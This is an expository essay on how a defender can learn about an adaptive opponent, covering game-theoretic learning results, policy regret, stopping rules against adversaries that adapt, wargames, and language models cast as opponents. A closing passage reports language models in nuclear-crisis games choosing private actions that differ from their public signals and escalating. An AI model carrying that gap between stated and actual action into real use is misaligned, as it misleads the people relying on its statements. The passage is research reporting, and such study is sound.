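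*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) compared a wider range of approaches on the problem of screening shipping containers for radioactive material. American customs officials had installed radiation sensors because they feared terrorists could use containers to smuggle in material for a dirty bomb or a nuclear device. A smuggler who learns where the sensors are can choose another route, so the value of screening depends on how he responds.

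Merrick and Parnell applied event trees, decision trees, game theory and several other methods to the same smuggling examples. They compared the methods' assumptions, the probabilities each one needs, the risk each one estimates and what a manager could learn from it. They found that judging the probabilities of an attacker's choices is complex, especially when the attacker adapts to the defence. Adversarial risk analysis and a related method helped to break that judgement into parts and showed explicitly how the risk shifts when the defender changes plans. This helps a manager who might otherwise treat the smuggler's route as fixed. But the examples were illustrative, so none of the methods' probabilities could be checked against the choices of actual smugglers.

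## What can be learned about an opponent during play

After 200 nights at North, the guard can stand at South for one night to test whether the intruder follows a fixed habit, rather than guess *h*, the probability that he does. If the intruder tries South again, he has a fixed habit, and the guard can stay at South and lose nothing from then on. If the intruder goes to North, he is watching the guard, who can return to North the next night.

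The guard loses an average of 3(1 − *h*) on the night of the test, compared with 1 for another night at North, so the extra loss is 2 − 3*h*. The test then reduces the loss by an average of *h* on every later night. If *h* is 0.5, the extra loss is 0.5, and one later night makes up for it. If *h* is 0.1, the extra loss is 1.7, and making up for it takes 17 nights. A guard who expects to be at the site for years should therefore run the test for almost any *h*, although moving permanently without a test makes sense only if *h* is above 2/3.

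This calculation assumes that the intruder shows his real response on the night of the test and doesn't change it afterwards. Either assumption can fail, especially if the intruder is also learning about the guard.

### When players learn to predict each other

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that two players who repeat the same game can learn to predict each other's play. The game has no last round, and each player sees every move. Each starts with a probability for every full plan the other might follow, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to them. If each player initially gives some probability, however small, to the plan the other is really following, their forecasts of each other's next move eventually become almost as good as if they knew those plans. When one player randomizes, the other learns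 the odds but still can't predict each draw.

Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a "grain of truth". Even a small initial probability is enough because evidence builds up quickly. Suppose the intruder draws lots and tries North one night in four, but the guard gives this plan only a 1% chance and is otherwise sure that the intruder tosses a fair coin. In four typical nights, the intruder tries North once and South three times. That sequence is 0.5 × 1.5³ ≈ 1.69 times as probable under the true plan as under the coin. At this rate, the guard should consider the two explanations equally probable after about 35 nights, and the true one nearly 5,000 times as probable after 100.

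Once both players forecast accurately and choose best responses, their moves come to resemble an equilibrium of the whole repeated game, which may differ greatly from the equilibrium of a single round. The survey article *Belief Learning* explains that patient players can sustain many patterns of play, so the theorem often does not determine which one they will reach.

Kalai and Lehrer's result also covers only the moves that actually happen. A guard who gives each of the two intruders a 50% chance has a grain of truth whichever one is real, but still can't tell them apart while standing at North. *Belief Learning* points out that mistakes about off-path behaviour can last forever here too. Kalai and Lehrer still get their result because they can change what the two plans would do in situations that never arise, until the plans form an equilibrium with the same moves. This doesn't help a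 guard who wants to know what would happen at South.

Whether the guard ever finds out depends on the guard's initial belief and patience. At *h* = 0.01, recovering the loss from the one-night test takes 197 later nights, so a guard with that belief who expects to leave in six months would be right never to run it.

### Why caution does not supply the grain of truth

No method of forecasting works against every possible plan, so a player can't meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition simply by ruling nothing out. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) shows this with an opponent who does the opposite of the forecast. The intruder goes to North whenever the guard's method gives North a probability of 50% or less, and to South otherwise. The forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points every night.

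Players therefore have to concentrate on some limited set of plans, and they should be able to choose it without already knowing what the opponent will do. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asks whether beliefs and a set of plans for each player could have these properties:

1. If both players use plans from their sets, each learns to predict the other.
2. The sets are diverse. They treat the two players alike and include simple variations on any plan they contain.
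3. Each player's set contains a best response to that player's own belief.

He proves that in a large class of games, no beliefs and sets have all three. The class includes rock-paper-scissors, the two-gate game and matching pennies, in which two people each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ.

Suppose the guard and the intruder each believe that the other draws lots every night at fixed but unknown odds. If they were right, each could learn the other's odds. But a guard who acts on an estimate of the odds covers North when the estimate is above 1/4 and South when it is below, which isn't drawing lots at fixed odds. The intruder does the same kind of thing, so each follows a plan that the other has ruled out. Nachbar says it is as if each player were certain of being the more sophisticated one. Richer beliefs don't solve the problem. If each player thinks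 the other remembers at most the last ten rounds, each one's best response requires remembering more than ten, which the other has ruled out.

The proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". For any guard's plan that doesn't randomize, such as covering whichever gate the intruder tried last night, there is an intruder's plan that goes to the uncovered gate every night. If the sets are diverse, the intruder's set includes this twin. If the guard can learn to predict every plan in that set, the guard will eventually predict the twin and see that the current plan is losing. A best response would have switched by then, so the current plan was never a best response to a belief that lets the guard learn to predict the twin. This rules out every non-random plan in the guard's set. Randomizing doesn't help, because a randomized plan can be a best response only if each non-random plan it might produce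 is one too.

One of Nachbar's examples shows how a player can keep losing without learning what the opponent is doing. In repeated matching pennies, each player believes that the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss the coin every time. One best response is to show either side in the first round and then always play the side that beats what the other player showed in that round. Suppose both start with heads. The player who wants to match stays with heads, and the player who wants to differ switches to tails for good. The player who wants to match then loses every round. Having seen both a head and a tail, this player is certain that the opponent is tossing a coin and has no reason to change.

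Tossing a coin every round would be the equilibrium, but it would be a best response here only if a player gave no probability to the other two plans, or if those plans happened to balance exactly in every round. In effect, the players would have to start in equilibrium instead of learning their way to it. Nachbar says that players need not fail, or even be likely to. He shows only that being cautious and rational does not guarantee success.

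In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replies that players only need to be able to predict the moves that follow when both sides choose best responses, not every plan in the set. If two friends want to meet at one of two cafés, an evil twin who always goes to the other café also misses the meeting, so a rational player can reasonably ignore him. Learning can then succeed in many coordination games. In matching pennies, however, the twin wins whatever the player loses, so he acts as any competent intruder would at the two gates. Norman finds that the conflict remains in this case, at least for players who care mostly about the near future.

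### Rational players with slightly uncertain aims

Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) reaches a pessimistic conclusion without restricting what the players believe or how they learn. It adds a small uncertainty about payoffs. In its example, two people play matching pennies for treats instead of money. Depending on which sides the coins show, one buys the other an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, and neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

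In the two-gate example, suppose both players care only about tonight. Whichever gates they settle on, one of them would want to switch. So if both players' forecasts are good, at least one player must be randomizing.

But a strictly rational player randomizes only between options that are exactly equal in value. If the intruder thinks the guard will cover North with probability *g*, the gates are equal for him only if getting in through North is worth exactly *g*/(1 − *g*) times as much as getting in through South. His forecast depends on what he has seen, and ten nights at two gates can produce only 4¹⁰, or about a million, different records. He can therefore reach at most about a million forecasts, each of which makes him indifferent at only one ratio. If the actual ratio of North's worth to South's could be any number in some range, the probability that it exactly matches one of these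 is zero. The same holds for the guard, so neither will randomize, and on any given night at least one of them is forecasting badly.

Patient players are harder to analyze, because they may use one night's choice to influence later ones. Foster and Young consider zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the available actions, and make small random changes to the payoffs. They show that, with probability one, at least one player's average forecasting error never shrinks to zero. If forecasts were accurate for a long stretch, neither player could expect to do much better than the value of the game, and both would have to randomize many rounds in a row. A player who does this must be indifferent between, say, choosing North throughout the stretch and choosing South throughout, and that indifference again has probability zero.

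This theorem depends on players being exactly rational. It need not hold for a player who will randomize between options that are almost equal, whereas Nachbar's result also covers players who come close enough to a best response. The theorem also doesn't rule out weaker forecasts that are still useful. Foster and Young note that an outside observer might still see each action about as often as the equilibrium predicts, as analysts did with penalty kicks. An intruder may know exactly which gate he will try, while the guard, who doesn't know his precise tastes, can say only that intruders of this sort choose North about a quarter of the time.

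### Do reasoning AI agents escape these results?

A March 2026 preprint, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, seems at first to contradict this. Kang (2026) argues that AI agents built on language models can settle into play close to an equilibrium without special training. The agent keeps a list of plans the opponent might be following, draws one at random according to their current probabilities, and plays a best response to that plan.

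Acting on a single draw can be a mistake when the agent is unsure. Kang proves that, if payoffs run from 0 to 1, the loss is at most the probability that two independent draws would disagree. With probabilities of 90% and 10% on two plans, this limit is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The loss approaches zero as evidence accumulates and nearly all the probability falls on one plan.

Kang's result differs from the impossibility results in its assumptions. Kang assumes a finite list of plans that includes the opponent's true plan, which provides the grain of truth that Nachbar found hard to justify. The wrong plans on the list must also lead to different predictions from the true plan in the situations that actually arise. The guard's two intruders don't meet this condition while the guard stays at North. Like Norman, Kang requires only good predictions of the moves that happen, and excludes a class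 of games that contains rock-paper-scissors. The two-gate game is also in this class, because each side can do better by randomizing than by choosing a fixed gate that the other side then responds to.

Kang also considers agents who don't know the payoffs in advance and see only their own, but keeps similar assumptions about what they can learn. He supports the theory with simulations of five games, from the prisoner's dilemma to a stylized contest between firms running marketing promotions. The theorem may be useful in markets where the likely strategies are few and familiar. It doesn't show that an agent could learn to predict an opponent who tries to be unpredictable or whose strategy isn't on the list of candidates.

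### Regret, and how the opponent would have reacted

Another approach is to aim only for low regret, without trying to predict the opponent. In the theory of online learning, *regret* is the difference between what a player lost and what they would have lost by playing the best single action in every round. A method learns in this sense if its regret per round shrinks towards zero. Some methods achieve this without assuming anything about where the losses come from.

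The usual definition of regret holds the opponent's past moves fixed. Suppose the intruder always goes to the gate that the guard left open the night before. A guard who stands at North for 200 nights loses 200. With the intruder's moves held fixed, standing at South on those nights would have lost nothing, so the calculated regret is 200. But if the guard had stood at South, the intruder would have gone to North and the guard would have lost about 600.

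Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that the usual definition is inadequate for opponents who adapt, and propose *policy regret* instead. Policy regret compares the player's loss with what the best single action would have lost if the player had used it from the start and the opponent had reacted to it. If *f*ₜ gives the loss in round *t* as a function of the player's moves *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, the two definitions are:

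Ordinary regret = Σ *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) − min over *x* of Σ *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

Policy regret = Σ *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) − min over *x* of Σ *f*ₜ(*x*, …, *x*)

The guard at North has a policy regret of 0 against the intruder who reacts a night late, and 200 against the intruder with a fixed habit. The log is the same in both cases, so the guard can't calculate policy regret from it.

The two measures can favour opposite behaviour. For example, suppose someone plays 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, a rule that copies the opponent's previous move. Each player scores 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer scores 5 and the other player scores 0.

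| | Score | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| **Always betray** | 104 | 0 | 196 |

A player who always betrays has no ordinary regret, because cooperating in any single round against the recorded moves would have scored less. A player who always cooperates seems to have missed 200 points only on the assumption that tit-for-tat would have kept cooperating after a betrayal.

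Arora and colleagues show that no method can keep policy regret low against every opponent with unlimited memory. For example, an opponent might use the player's first move to decide whether to treat the player well or badly for the rest of the game. The player can't know beforehand which first move leads to good treatment. After a wrong guess, the loss continues in every round, even if the player learns of the mistake.

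An opponent's limited memory makes a player's mistakes reversible. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018) defines an opponent with a memory of size *m* as one whose effect on the player depends only on the player's current move and the *m* moves before it. If the intruder remembers three nights and the guard stands at South for 30, then from the fourth night the intruder behaves as though the guard had always been there, so the last 27 nights show his response to the new plan.

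Arora and colleagues turn this into a general technique. They take a method with low ordinary regret and make it hold each action for a block of rounds. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes why each block must be longer than the opponent's memory. Average policy regret then shrinks to zero, although more slowly than ordinary regret would against an opponent who doesn't react.

The guard still needs some idea of how long the intruder's memory is, and people sometimes hold grudges for years. Policy regret is also a weak standard, because it compares the guard's results only with those of repeating one action. Standing at North every night has no policy regret even though it loses 1 a night, while a guard who knew that the intruder reacts one night late could alternate between the gates and catch him every time.

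### Choosing a plan for the next game

Regret adds up losses over all rounds, but a planner often cares much more about one future occasion and treats the earlier rounds as practice. Lyu and Xu (2026) study this problem in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*. A player tries a plan in practice games, decides when to stop practicing, and then either uses the plan in the next game or declines to. The opponent sees the practice games and may learn from them.

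Their example is a game with eight stones. Players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent starts by taking two and can then win with perfect play, so the player needs the opponent to make a mistake. The player can choose which position to leave in the hope of an error there. But the opponent becomes less likely to make that error each time they reach the position, so the player's record of wins may look impressive even as the weakness disappears.

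Suppose a player wants a plan with at least a 60% chance of winning the next game, and accepts a 5% risk of choosing one that falls short. Against one opponent, a plan always has a 65% chance of winning. Against another, it has the same chance for the first 500 practice games, but then the opponent fixes the weakness it exploits and the chance falls to 50%. If the player stops after game 500 and uses the plan, it will meet the 60% target against only the first opponent. No analysis of the results so far could tell the two opponents apart, because those results have exactly the same distribution against both. Playing another game would provide evidence about the change, but it would also give the opponent another chance to change.

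More evidence therefore never establishes what an adaptive opponent will do next, although it would for a fixed one. In the one-night test at South, the guard learned what the intruder did that night. To use the result, the guard had to assume that the intruder would do the same the next night.

The player also can't use a stopping rule that the opponent can track. If the player stops as soon as the results pass some statistical test, an opponent who has seen the same results can work out when that happens and fix the weakness just before the next game. Lyu and Xu prove that no such rule can both keep the risk of a bad choice low and reliably choose a good plan. Tossing a coin at the end to decide whether to use the plan doesn't help, because the opponent still knows when the toss will happen. The stopping time itself has to depend on something the opponent can't see.

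Even then, the opponent can pick a game in advance and fix the weakness right after it. To keep the risk at 5%, the player must have at most a 5% chance of stopping after any given game and choosing the plan. But if the plan is good, the player should choose it with a probability of at least 95%. The player therefore needs at least 19 possible stopping points, or at least 99 if both error rates are 1%.

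Each of those chances also has to rest on enough evidence. If *q* is the target, Δ the margin and ε the accepted error, the number of practice games must be of the order of

*q*(1 − *q*) / (εΔ²).

With a target of 0.6 and a margin of 0.05, *q*(1 − *q*)/Δ² is 0.24/0.0025 = 96. Dividing by 0.05 gives 1,920. If the player knew that the opponent never changed, the order would be 96 × log(1/ε), or 288. The gap grows quickly as the player becomes more careful:

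| Accepted error | Opponent might change | Opponent known not to change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,920 | 288 |
| 1% | 9,600 | 442 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 663 |

These figures are orders of magnitude that leave out the constants. For a 5% error, Lyu and Xu's bounds put the minimum somewhere between 120 and 124,800 games when the players see only wins and losses, so 1,920 is not a reliable figure for planning how many games to play. The theory does establish how the required number of games grows. Against a fixed opponent, each further batch of games multiplies the odds in favour of the truth, so greater certainty takes few extra games. This doesn't hold if the opponent might change after the last game. The player then needs more games even if the opponent never does change, because the player has to allow for the possibility.

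### How the stopping rule works

Lyu and Xu also give a rule, called SPAR, that achieves this rate. The player keeps a running score that measures the evidence for the plan. In the example, each win multiplies the score by about 1.021 and each loss by about 0.969, so the average multiplier is 1 when the winning chance is exactly 60%. Whenever a win would push the score over a cap, the player resets it to the cap and adds the excess to a separate total. Before starting, the player secretly draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and stops and uses the plan when the total reaches that number.

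The probability of having stopped by any given game then equals the total, capped at 1. The total rises in small steps, so no single game is a likely stopping point. Once the plan falls below the target, the total is expected to grow by at most 5% more, which limits the risk of a bad choice to 5%.

The rule can work only if the opponent adapts slowly. If a margin of 0.05 has to last 1,920 games, the chance of winning can fall by only about 0.0026 percentage points per game. When the margin can disappear much faster than the evidence accumulates, no rule can both avoid bad choices and reliably find good ones, however many practice games the player can play.

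The theory also assumes that once the plan has fallen below the target, it doesn't rise above it again while the player keeps using it, and that the opponent doesn't know when practice ends. The second assumption is hard to meet outside a computer, because a burglar can often tell a drill from a night when the vault is full, and an enemy can usually tell an exercise from an invasion.

To test the rule, Lyu and Xu simulated several opponents. In one simulation, the player had two plans and up to 250,000 practice games. The first plan always had a 55% chance of winning, below the target of 60%. The second started at 65%, dropped to 62% after its 100th win, and then to 50% after its 100,000th. In 97.1% of runs, SPAR chose a plan that still met the target. A likelihood-ratio test, a standard method for fixed chances of winning, did so in 53.3%. SPAR also used about 25,000 fewer games on average.

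Much of that gap probably comes from the setup of the comparison. The likelihood-ratio test compared a 65% chance of winning with a 60% chance. When the real chance is 62%, the results slightly favor 60% on average, so the test can miss a plan that is still good enough. SPAR was set to detect smaller margins in this simulation. In two other simulations, where the plan's chance of winning fell gradually with use, SPAR chose correctly in 94.5% and 96.7% of runs.

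### Rock-paper-scissors against a bot that learns

Lyu and Xu also used data from an experiment by Brockbank and Vul (2024), *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*. People played hundreds of rounds against simple computer opponents, some of which looked for patterns in the players' moves. One of these bots counted how often the player repeated the previous move, switched to the move that beats it, or switched to the move that loses to it. It predicted that the player would do whichever had been most common, and played the move that would beat the predicted one. People could notice and change simple patterns from one move to the next, but did much worse with more complex ones.

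Twenty-one participants played 300 rounds against the counting bot. Lyu and Xu started from the bot's counts after round 100 of each match and let their procedure choose the player's moves from then on. It could keep repeating, keep switching up or keep switching down. It tried these plans briefly in turn and used SPAR on the first that looked promising. The more it used a plan, the more easily the bot predicted it.

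With a target of 55% and 80 more rounds, the procedure chose a plan that still met the target in 8.81% of replays, compared with 4.76% for the likelihood-ratio test. With 200 rounds, its success rate fell to 1.55%, and the other methods never chose a plan. The procedure did worse with more rounds because its first trial lasted 32 rounds instead of 2, which gave the bot more time to learn.

Even the better method found a good plan less than a tenth of the time, even though the bot it played against only keeps three counts. The method's only information was whether it had won each round. Someone who knew the bot's rule could keep the same three counts, work out its next move and beat it in every round without a tie. A model of how an opponent adapts can therefore be far more useful than a long list of results, but only if the model is right.

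### Learning an opponent's aims, and opponents who hide them

A planner who can publicly commit to odds can learn what the opponent wants more directly, by announcing different odds and observing how he responds. In the earlier example, the intruder's responses at 60% and 80% coverage of North showed that North was worth between 1.5 and 4 times as much to him as South. The guard can then try 70%, and each further announcement can halve the range of coverage within which the intruder switches gates. Ten halvings narrow a range to about a thousandth of its original width. The guard must keep to each set of odds long enough for the intruder to believe them.

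This information is valuable when the intruder's aims differ from the guard's losses. Suppose the intruder only wants to get in and doesn't care which gate he uses, while the guard still loses 3 if he enters at North and 1 if he enters at South. A guard who has learned this can cover North on 51% of nights, which is enough to make the intruder prefer South, and lose 0.51 a night. If the guard instead used the equilibrium odds of 75%, which he could have worked out without learning anything about the intruder, he would lose 0.75 a night.

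But an intruder who knows that the guard is learning can act as though he wanted something else. If he keeps trying North until the guard covers it on nearly 75% of nights, he looks like someone who values North almost three times as much as South. Once the guard settles on about 75%, the intruder switches to South and gets in on three nights in four instead of about half. He gets in less often while he is pretending. When the guard covers North on 60% of nights, for instance, the intruder has to keep trying North and gets in on 40% of nights, though he could get in on 60% by using South. If the game is long enough, his later gains outweigh these early losses.

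He can't gain by exaggerating further as long as he has to keep up the act. If he seemed to value North nine times as much as South, the guard would cover North on just under 90% of nights and still expect him to go there. He would have to go there to stay in character, and he would get in only about one night in ten.

The guard therefore loses 0.75 a night, the same as if the guard had never tried to learn. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, found that this result is normal. When an attacker manipulates a defender who learns from his responses, she usually arrives at the plan she could have calculated from her own losses alone. They suggest that she commit in advance to a policy for using what she learns, chosen with the attacker's incentive to lie in mind.

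An opponent who can fake a fixed habit and drop the act at the right moment is more dangerous. One example is the intruder who watches the guard and gains 3 at North and 1 at South. Suppose the guard, before testing South, moves most of the valuables away from North, so that he would lose only 0.5 to a break-in there during the test. This gives the intruder a reason to pretend that he has a fixed habit. If the test lasts two nights and the intruder goes to North on the first, he gains 0.5, the guard returns to North, and the intruder gains 1 at South on each of the next two nights, for a total of 2.5. If he tries South on both test nights and fails, the guard puts the valuables back and moves to South for good, and the intruder takes 3 at North on the third night.

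A third night of testing would make the pretence unprofitable, because the opponent would be giving up 3.5 to gain 3. Leaving the valuables where they were would also make it unprofitable, since he could then take 3 at North on the first night of the test and would have nothing to wait for. The guard could also move the valuables in and out at random and in secret. An attack on North would then be worth the same on average on any night, so the opponent would have no reason to delay it.

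## Wargames, human stand-ins and simulated opponents

Spending a night at South could show the guard how the intruder responds, but it may lead to a break-in at North, and the intruder may deliberately mislead the guard. A rehearsal is much less risky. The guard could ask a colleague to play the intruder, look up how other people behaved in similar games, or describe the site to a language model and have it choose a gate as the intruder. All three can supply a response to a plan that nobody has used, while the log contains no such responses.

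The response comes from a stand-in, however, so the guard has to judge how closely the stand-in resembles the intruder. Suppose the guard puts *h*, the probability that the intruder follows a fixed habit, at 0.5. The colleague has probability *c* of acting as the intruder would, whether or not the intruder follows the habit. If the colleague tries South with the guard standing there, *h* rises to *c*. Moving to South makes sense only if *h* is above 2/3, so the rehearsal can change the guard's decision only if *c* is above 2/3.

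Rehearsing with the same colleague for 20 evenings would show more precisely how often that colleague goes to North. It would not raise *c*, because more rehearsals do not make the colleague more like the intruder.

### What a wargame can find

In a wargame, people make decisions for the opposing sides, and an umpire or a set of rules determines the results. War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, quotes a reporter who watched officers play one there in 1914. He thought the word "game" was misleading, because the officers did not care who won and wanted "to profit by the very mistakes made".

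Wargames are good for finding responses that the planner had not listed. The guard's payoff table has two columns because the guard thought of two gates. A colleague playing the intruder, free to use any method, might climb the wall or arrive at North dressed as the guard's relief. A forecast based on the log could not have given the guard either idea, because it assigns probabilities only to options already in the log. After seeing the climb once, the guard can measure the wall, and it no longer matters whether the colleague thinks like the intruder.

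In Foreign Policy's *I Was the Russian Commander in a War Game* (2026), the person who played the Russian side describes defeating NATO. If the rules were realistic, NATO planners can learn from the game that Russia could win this way, but not how likely a real Russian commander is to try it.

The scope of the game also affects what players can find. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that single-focus games have struggled to show the connections between small hostile acts in the far north, such as damage to undersea cables, jamming of satellite navigation and attempts to influence politics in Greenland.

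A wargame can't show how often an opponent would choose each response. Games that need expert players are expensive, so organisers can't repeat the same game hundreds of times. If the side playing the enemy escalates in 3 games out of 10, the long-run rate for players of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. That range accounts only for the small number of games, and it applies to the real enemy only if the players behave as the enemy would.

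The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran a wargame as a randomized trial in 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played a country defending an ally against a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups and told only one group how far the rival had adopted AI. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. With so few players, the trial could have detected only a large difference.

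CSIS fixed the rival's moves in advance, so the rival escalated whatever the players did. This made the two groups easier to compare, but it meant the trial could only measure how experienced professionals respond to an escalating rival, not how a rival would respond to them.

### Players who think like their own side

The person playing the enemy usually comes from the planner's side. In December 2023, for example, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a game about a conflict over Taiwan, with one American council made up of people and another run by AI. The institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) states that institute staff played China. They may have known a lot about Chinese policy, but the game recorded what people at an American institute would do in China's place.

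Having a colleague play the opponent can do more harm than adding random error to the results. A planner and a colleague with the same training may overlook the same moves, so the planner can finish the game more confident in a bad plan. For example, if neither thinks of climbing a wall, ten rehearsals in which nobody climbs it will make the wall seem safe.

Even people from the right group can be poor stand-ins if they are only imagining the situation. Wright (2025), in *Who will we—and they—be on Day 30 or Day 1000 in deterrence?*, describes an experiment in which researchers asked women to imagine a male job interviewer asking them sexually inappropriate questions. Most expected to feel angry and to challenge him. When the researchers put a separate group of women through such an interview, the women more often felt afraid than angry and tended simply to answer the questions.

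Wright draws on many studies in which calm people misjudge what they will do when frightened, angry or tempted. In the Second World War, air force leaders on both sides consistently underestimated how well bombed populations would adapt. A wargame player sitting safely at a table has the same difficulty imagining a commander on the hundredth day of a war, even if both come from the same country and went to the same staff college.

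Some of these errors are predictable enough to correct. American students overestimated how happy or unhappy a football result would make them a few days later, but their forecasts improved if they first described a typical day. Wright recommends that analysts think through a typical day in a conflict of the relevant intensity before judging how an event will affect a decision.

### Predicting people from other people's games

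People in laboratory experiments make their own choices for real money, rather than pretending to be someone else. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 93,460 decisions from 4,673 Americans in 2,416 games. In each game, two players each chose once between two options. Players faced a new opponent every time and got no results until the end, so the data show how people play a game the first time they see it.

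The researchers trained a neural network, a flexible statistical model, to predict from the payoffs what share of people would choose each option. They then scored simpler models by how much of the network's improvement over random guessing each one achieved:

| Model | Share of the network's improvement |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 22% |
| One step of reasoning, with errors and dislike of risk | 82% |
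| Two steps, with the size of the errors depending on the game | 96% |
| Steps and errors both depending on the game | 97% |
| Neural network | 100% |

These figures show that equilibrium badly predicted how people first played these games, while a model of people who reason one step ahead and make mistakes did well. Most of the remaining gap closed when the model allowed people to make more mistakes in harder games. The figures are not percentages of choices predicted correctly.

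The models represent mistakes with a formula. If a player expects option A to be worth *D* more than option B, the probability of choosing A is

1 / (1 + e^(−η*D*)),

where a higher η means fewer mistakes. Suppose a watching intruder chooses this way and sees the guard at South. North is then worth 3 to him and South is worth 0, so he goes to North with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3η)), which is at least 50% for any η that isn't negative. The guard would lose at least 1.5 a night at South, compared with at most 1 at North, and should stay.

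The guard gets this clear answer only by assuming that the intruder weighs the payoffs at all. More laboratory data would improve the estimate of η but not of *h*.

The network's accuracy carried over to games it had not seen, within limits. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues repeatedly set aside a random tenth of the games for testing, according to the 2024 preprint of *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. But all the games came from the same generator, with two options for each player and payoffs from 1 to 50 points. The researchers also left out every game whose equilibria all require randomizing, including the two-gate game and matching pennies.

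A follow-up with 500 new games and 1,008 new people tested the index of how hard each game is, rather than the network's predictions. People took longer on harder games (a correlation of 0.23) and were less certain (0.24). Both correlations are real but weak.

The stakes were also low. Each point was worth one cent, so players could win at most 50 cents on top of the $2 fee. We don't know whether the same people would play similarly for a month's wages. Professionals with years of practice take penalty kicks for far higher stakes, and their choices fit the equilibrium closely, but this dataset leaves out games of that kind.

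Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, tried to predict play in games for which no human data existed. They started with a game in which each of two players asks for an amount of money from 11 to 20 and gets a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other. They instructed copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, to reason to different depths, as in level-k models. They then adjusted the mix of copies until its answers matched those of fewer than 200 real players, and checked it on variants of the game.

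The check on variants matters because a bad instruction can fit one game perfectly. If people sharing $20 give away between $6 and $9, a model told to pick a number from 6 to 9 will match them, but that instruction makes no sense when they have only $5 to share. An instruction to be self-interested but fair can apply to both amounts. Copies of GPT-4o that played historical figures or personality types also matched some games but failed on others.

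Manning and Horton then defined a population of 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people play one each. In the average game, their simulated players assigned the actions people took 1.54 times the probability that GPT-4o assigned without special instructions, 1.38 times the probability predicted by equilibrium, and 1.48 times the probability predicted by the cognitive hierarchy model.

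This is good evidence that a simulation can predict responses nobody has recorded. Because the 1,500 games are a random sample, the result holds for the whole population of 883,320 games, but not for games outside it. The result also describes strangers recruited online who are playing for the first time. A planner who knows nothing about an opponent could reasonably start from figures like these, but they would be less useful against an opponent who has watched the planner for 200 nights.

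### Language models as the opponent

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 had language models play a state in a crisis. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), a report from the National Security Institute, describes one from November 2025 in which a model played Russia against people whose job is to think about Russia. They were fifteen defence attachés and other senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The model, which Wolfe calls "ChatGPT 4.0", was an off-the-shelf system that was already old.

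The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. Over five turns, the attachés tried to agree on a response by majority, and ChatGPT produced a single Russian decision. Its instructions gave weights to Russian institutions, the greatest to Putin's regime, and included a penalty for escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

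When Norway tried to board the platform, the simulated Russia blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. Some attachés wanted to keep pressing and others wanted restraint. At another point, the simulated Russia invented a legal basis for its presence, and the attachés argued about how to answer this false but plausible claim. The language model playing Russia set off the kind of debate that wargames are good at provoking.

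ChatGPT also made factual mistakes. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime safety convention that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, doesn't provide for such zones. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, although Russia doesn't sell any there.

Wolfe asked the attachés and four outside experts on Russia to judge whether the behaviour was plausible, instead of comparing it with real Russian decisions. They recognised the ambiguity and gradual pressure, but thought the simulated Russia was too rational. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons and never overreacted. Wolfe gives two likely reasons: escalation was penalised, and such models tend to give measured, consensus-style answers.

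A more serious problem for studying responses is that participants sometimes felt that the pressure was predetermined, whatever NATO did. The instructions allowed for reactions, such as adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight if NATO used force, but these adjustments made little difference. The simulated Russia changed the form of its pressure in response to NATO's moves, as the boarding shows, but it changed the overall level much less.

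Wolfe suggests larger changes, such as a much greater appetite for risk after a humiliation. This might make the behaviour more realistic, but the response to humiliation would then depend on what the people writing the instructions believed. Expert reviewers can't fully correct for this because they are likely to mark down moves that surprise them, and planners most need warning of the surprising moves a real opponent would make.

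Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models play both sides. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, so each had to anticipate the other. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

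Results depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. Claude won all its games against other models without a deadline but only a third with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75%. Claude's record against GPT-5.2 went from 3–0 to 0–3. The number of games was small, but the results suggest that a planner who used one of these models as an opponent could get very different play from it by changing a line of the scenario.

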